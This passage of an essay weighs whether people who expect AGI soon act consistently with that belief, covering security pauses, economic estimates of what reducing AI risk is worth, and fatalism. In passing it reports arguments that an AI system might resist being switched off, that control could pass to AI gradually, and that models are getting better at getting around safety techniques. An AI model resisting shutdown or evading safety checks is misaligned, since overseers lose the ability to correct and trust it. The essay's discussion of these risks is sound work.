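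*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) also reports his argument that companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. He said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. He warned that if companies later tried to slow down for safety, an adversary could steal their methods and race ahead. He thought better security would take at least months, possibly 6 to 12. He admitted that few people share his view, but thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it.

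Karnofsky started from similar facts and reached the opposite conclusion. He saw no way to protect models from state-backed thieves within about two years without something like a pause, and took this as a reason to drop the requirement. He and Christiano differ partly because they have different kinds of security in mind. Stopping the world's best-resourced attackers might take years, while stopping unsophisticated ones might take less than a year. A company could accept Karnofsky's argument about the best-resourced attackers and still adopt Christiano's shorter pause.

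The rest of their disagreement is about what rivals would do in the meantime. Both men expect very powerful AI soon and take the danger seriously, so neither their timelines nor their level of concern explains their different advice.

### Commentators who live as usual

Paying into a pension is compatible with expecting AGI soon, because savings matter most if the forecast is wrong. A commentator who warns of AGI but has a pension and an ordinary job may still look less serious than Christiano. It is harder to explain why someone who thinks AI might kill them doesn't spend their life trying to prevent it.

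Self-preservation is reason enough to work on AI risk only for people with a great deal of influence, though some people say it is enough for anyone. Suppose someone could lower the chance of human extinction by one in ten billion by working on the problem for a year. If they value their own life at $10 million, the reduction in their own risk is worth a tenth of a cent, so a purely selfish person in that position should carry on as usual, however frightened they are.

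The same year of work is worth far more to everyone else combined. One ten-billionth of the world's 8 billion people is 0.8 of a life. A person who cares about strangers may think that is a good use of a year, or may prefer to give to a health charity that could save more lives. The charge against the commentator therefore depends on a forecast and on the moral premise that they ought to make a large sacrifice for other people, which many people decline to do even about undisputed dangers.

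Commentators usually have more influence than their readers. A columnist with a million readers who expects AGI within two years can easily write about it, so one who makes the forecast in a single column and never mentions it again is harder to excuse. They may have decided that nothing they write would help, or that repeating the warning would bore people. They may also never have held the belief firmly enough for it to affect their work.

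### Optimists who see little danger

Someone who expects AGI soon and thinks it will almost certainly go well isn't inconsistent, because they never said it could be catastrophic. Critics have to argue that this person underestimates the danger.

Bengio would like very intelligent systems to be kind, which is one reason for optimism, but he thinks the evidence points the other way. People and countries keep to bargains partly because neither side can be confident of defeating the other, and a much more capable AI system might lack that reason. A system with almost any goal might also resist being switched off, since it couldn't achieve the goal afterwards.

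Growiec and Prettner (2026) add in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a takeover doesn't require hostility. Companies might hand more and more decisions to AI because a company that insisted on human approval would be slower and lose business. People could lose control this way even if no AI system tried to seize it.

Other optimists trust companies to build safe products because unsafe ones are bad for business. Bengio's counterexamples are fossil fuels and thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. In both cases companies profited while other people bore much of the harm. AI engineers also have less control over their product than most engineers do, because they design how a system learns and can't directly specify what it will do.

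Bengio concludes that people should want very strong evidence before they decide there is nothing to worry about. This standard is stricter for optimists than for pessimists, which is reasonable when needless worry delays some benefits and wrongly dismissing the risk could do permanent harm. Optimists can reply, as Bostrom does, that people will also die because of delay. Anyone who replies this way accepts that there is a risk and weighs it against the harm of waiting, so the disagreement is about how much caution is justified.

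### A price for taking the risk seriously

Economists measure how much people care about a danger by what they will give up to avoid it. Suppose people would pay 1% of the value of a life to avoid a 1% risk of death, and a life is worth $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use. Each person would then pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk of dying because of AI. For 340 million Americans, the total is $34 trillion, more than the country produces in a year.

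Nobody knows how to remove the whole risk, but a ten-year programme that removed a tenth of it would be worth $10,000 per person. Spread over the ten years, that is $340 billion a year for the country, or about 1% of GDP.

The economist Charles Jones reached a similar figure in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He argued that spending at least 1% of GDP a year could be justified even if people gave no weight to future generations. He compared this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

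The $100,000 figure calls for some caution because economists estimate the value of a life largely from small risks, such as the extra pay workers demand for slightly more dangerous jobs. Many households couldn't find $100,000 for any purpose. The pandemic also suggests that countries pay less than the formula implies. By the formula, removing a 0.3% risk would be worth $30,000 per person. The 4% of GDP that countries paid was only about $2,500 per person, although the measures removed only part of the risk.

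Growiec and Prettner find that a planner choosing on behalf of everyone would pay a lot to reduce even a small risk of extinction, and might prefer not to build transformative AI at all if the risk couldn't be brought down to zero. The result depends on how much extra wealth can improve well-being. If well-being has an upper limit, no amount of growth can make up for a large risk of losing everything. For example, if unlimited wealth would make life only 20% better, people should accept at most a 17% risk to get it.

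If well-being can keep rising without limit, enough growth can outweigh the danger. Growiec and Prettner credit this result to earlier work by Jones but consider the assumption unrealistic. They find that even under this assumption, the planner would pay a great deal to make AI safer. Bostrom's limit of 97% is much higher because he counts extra years of life, which don't lose their value the way extra money does.

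Growiec and Prettner call the present level of investment in AI safety alarmingly low. It is far below 1% of GDP, as a rough upper limit shows. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. If the company spent all its revenue on safety at that rate for a year, the total would be about $67 billion, or a fifth of 1% of American GDP. Its real safety budget must be much smaller, because it also pays for training models and serving customers. Mowshowitz puts its commitments for computing power alone at roughly $800 billion.

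The same arithmetic applies to an optimist who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000. Reducing that risk by a tenth over ten years would still be worth $34 billion a year to Americans. Anyone who opposes spending on that scale should be able to explain why they think the risk is even smaller, or why the money wouldn't reduce it.

The second explanation is plausible for very short timelines. If AGI is a year or two away, there isn't time to train new researchers, and extra billions might mostly raise salaries. A country or company could then show that it takes the risk seriously by giving up something other than money, such as a few months of faster progress. Spending is also a better measure of how seriously societies take the risk than of how seriously individuals do. Everyone benefits when someone else pays for safety, so a person who contributes nothing may take the risk seriously but rely on others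 to pay.

### How certainty can weaken a response

People who are very sure about AGI may do less about its dangers than people who are unsure, partly because of fatalism. If the chance of success follows a logistic curve, effort raises it most when it is near even. Someone who gives humanity a 1% chance would then expect the same effort to help about a twenty-fifth as much as someone who gives it an even chance would. Someone that pessimistic might reasonably decide to spend their remaining time with their family.

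Karnofsky tries to reduce AI risk a little at a time, and doesn't think that people must either take dramatically better precautions or face almost certain disaster. If each improvement removes a similar amount of risk, a pessimist has as much reason to help as anyone else. A fatalist therefore needs to be confident about how effort affects the outcome, as well as about the outcome itself.

Expecting AGI soon can also lead people to neglect slow work that others depend on. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to test whether its models could help people make biological weapons. By the time these trials end, more powerful models are available, so the results are less useful for judging current danger. A company that expects AGI in two years might reasonably stop funding such studies. But Anthropic attributes the lack of political support for stronger rules to weak evidence, and fewer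 careful studies would leave governments with even less to base them on.

Trust in future AI can also weaken the response to AGI's risks. Patel describes a common hope that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence while they are rapidly improving one another. This hope gives companies a reason to continue even though they can't yet solve the problem. But Anthropic, whose models already do some of its safety research, warns in its prospectus that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. It also reports that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, so its ability to measure how well they are aligned may decline.

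Growiec and Prettner argue that people will have to solve the problem by the first critical attempt, because they couldn't correct a system that had already taken control. If so, a company that plans to rely on AI to solve it should say what evidence would make it trust the AI's answer, and what it will do if that evidence doesn't arrive in time.

### Whether short timelines go with greater concern

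Experts can take AI's risks seriously whether or not they expect AGI soon. Christiano and Kokotajlo expect very powerful AI soon and fear that people will lose control of it. Ord's median estimate is 2038, but he has spent much of his career on risks to humanity's future. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change and oppose drastic measures against superintelligence, but they want much stronger defences against misuse.

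There are still good reasons to expect some connection between expecting AGI soon and worrying about it. If AGI comes sooner, people will have had less time to make it safe, so someone who starts to expect it earlier should usually raise their estimate of the danger. Worry can also lead people to expect AGI sooner, since those who worry about AI may read more about it and come across more forecasts of early arrival.

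Surveys could easily exaggerate the link between expecting AGI soon and thinking it dangerous. Suppose two people both think AGI would have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, but one gives it a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and the other gives it 50%. If asked for the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030, the first should answer 3% and the second 15%, although they agree about how dangerous AGI is. It would be better to ask separately when people expect AGI and how likely they think it is to cause a catastrophe if it arrives.

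In Anthropic's October 2026 survey, the company's staff were far more likely than American workers in general to expect AI to be able to do most of their work by 2030. Those answers are about what AI will be able to do, and someone who gave them could be hopeful or afraid. In its prospectus, the company acknowledges that concern about existential risk exists "within our organization", so at least some of its staff are afraid.

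Comparing Anthropic's staff with the public would still be a poor test of whether short timelines cause concern. Many employees chose a company known for warning about AI, and people who found the danger intolerable may have refused to join or, like Coxon, left. A better study would survey the same people before and after a surprise such as METR's November report, and record whether those who came to expect AGI sooner also became more concerned and changed what they were doing.
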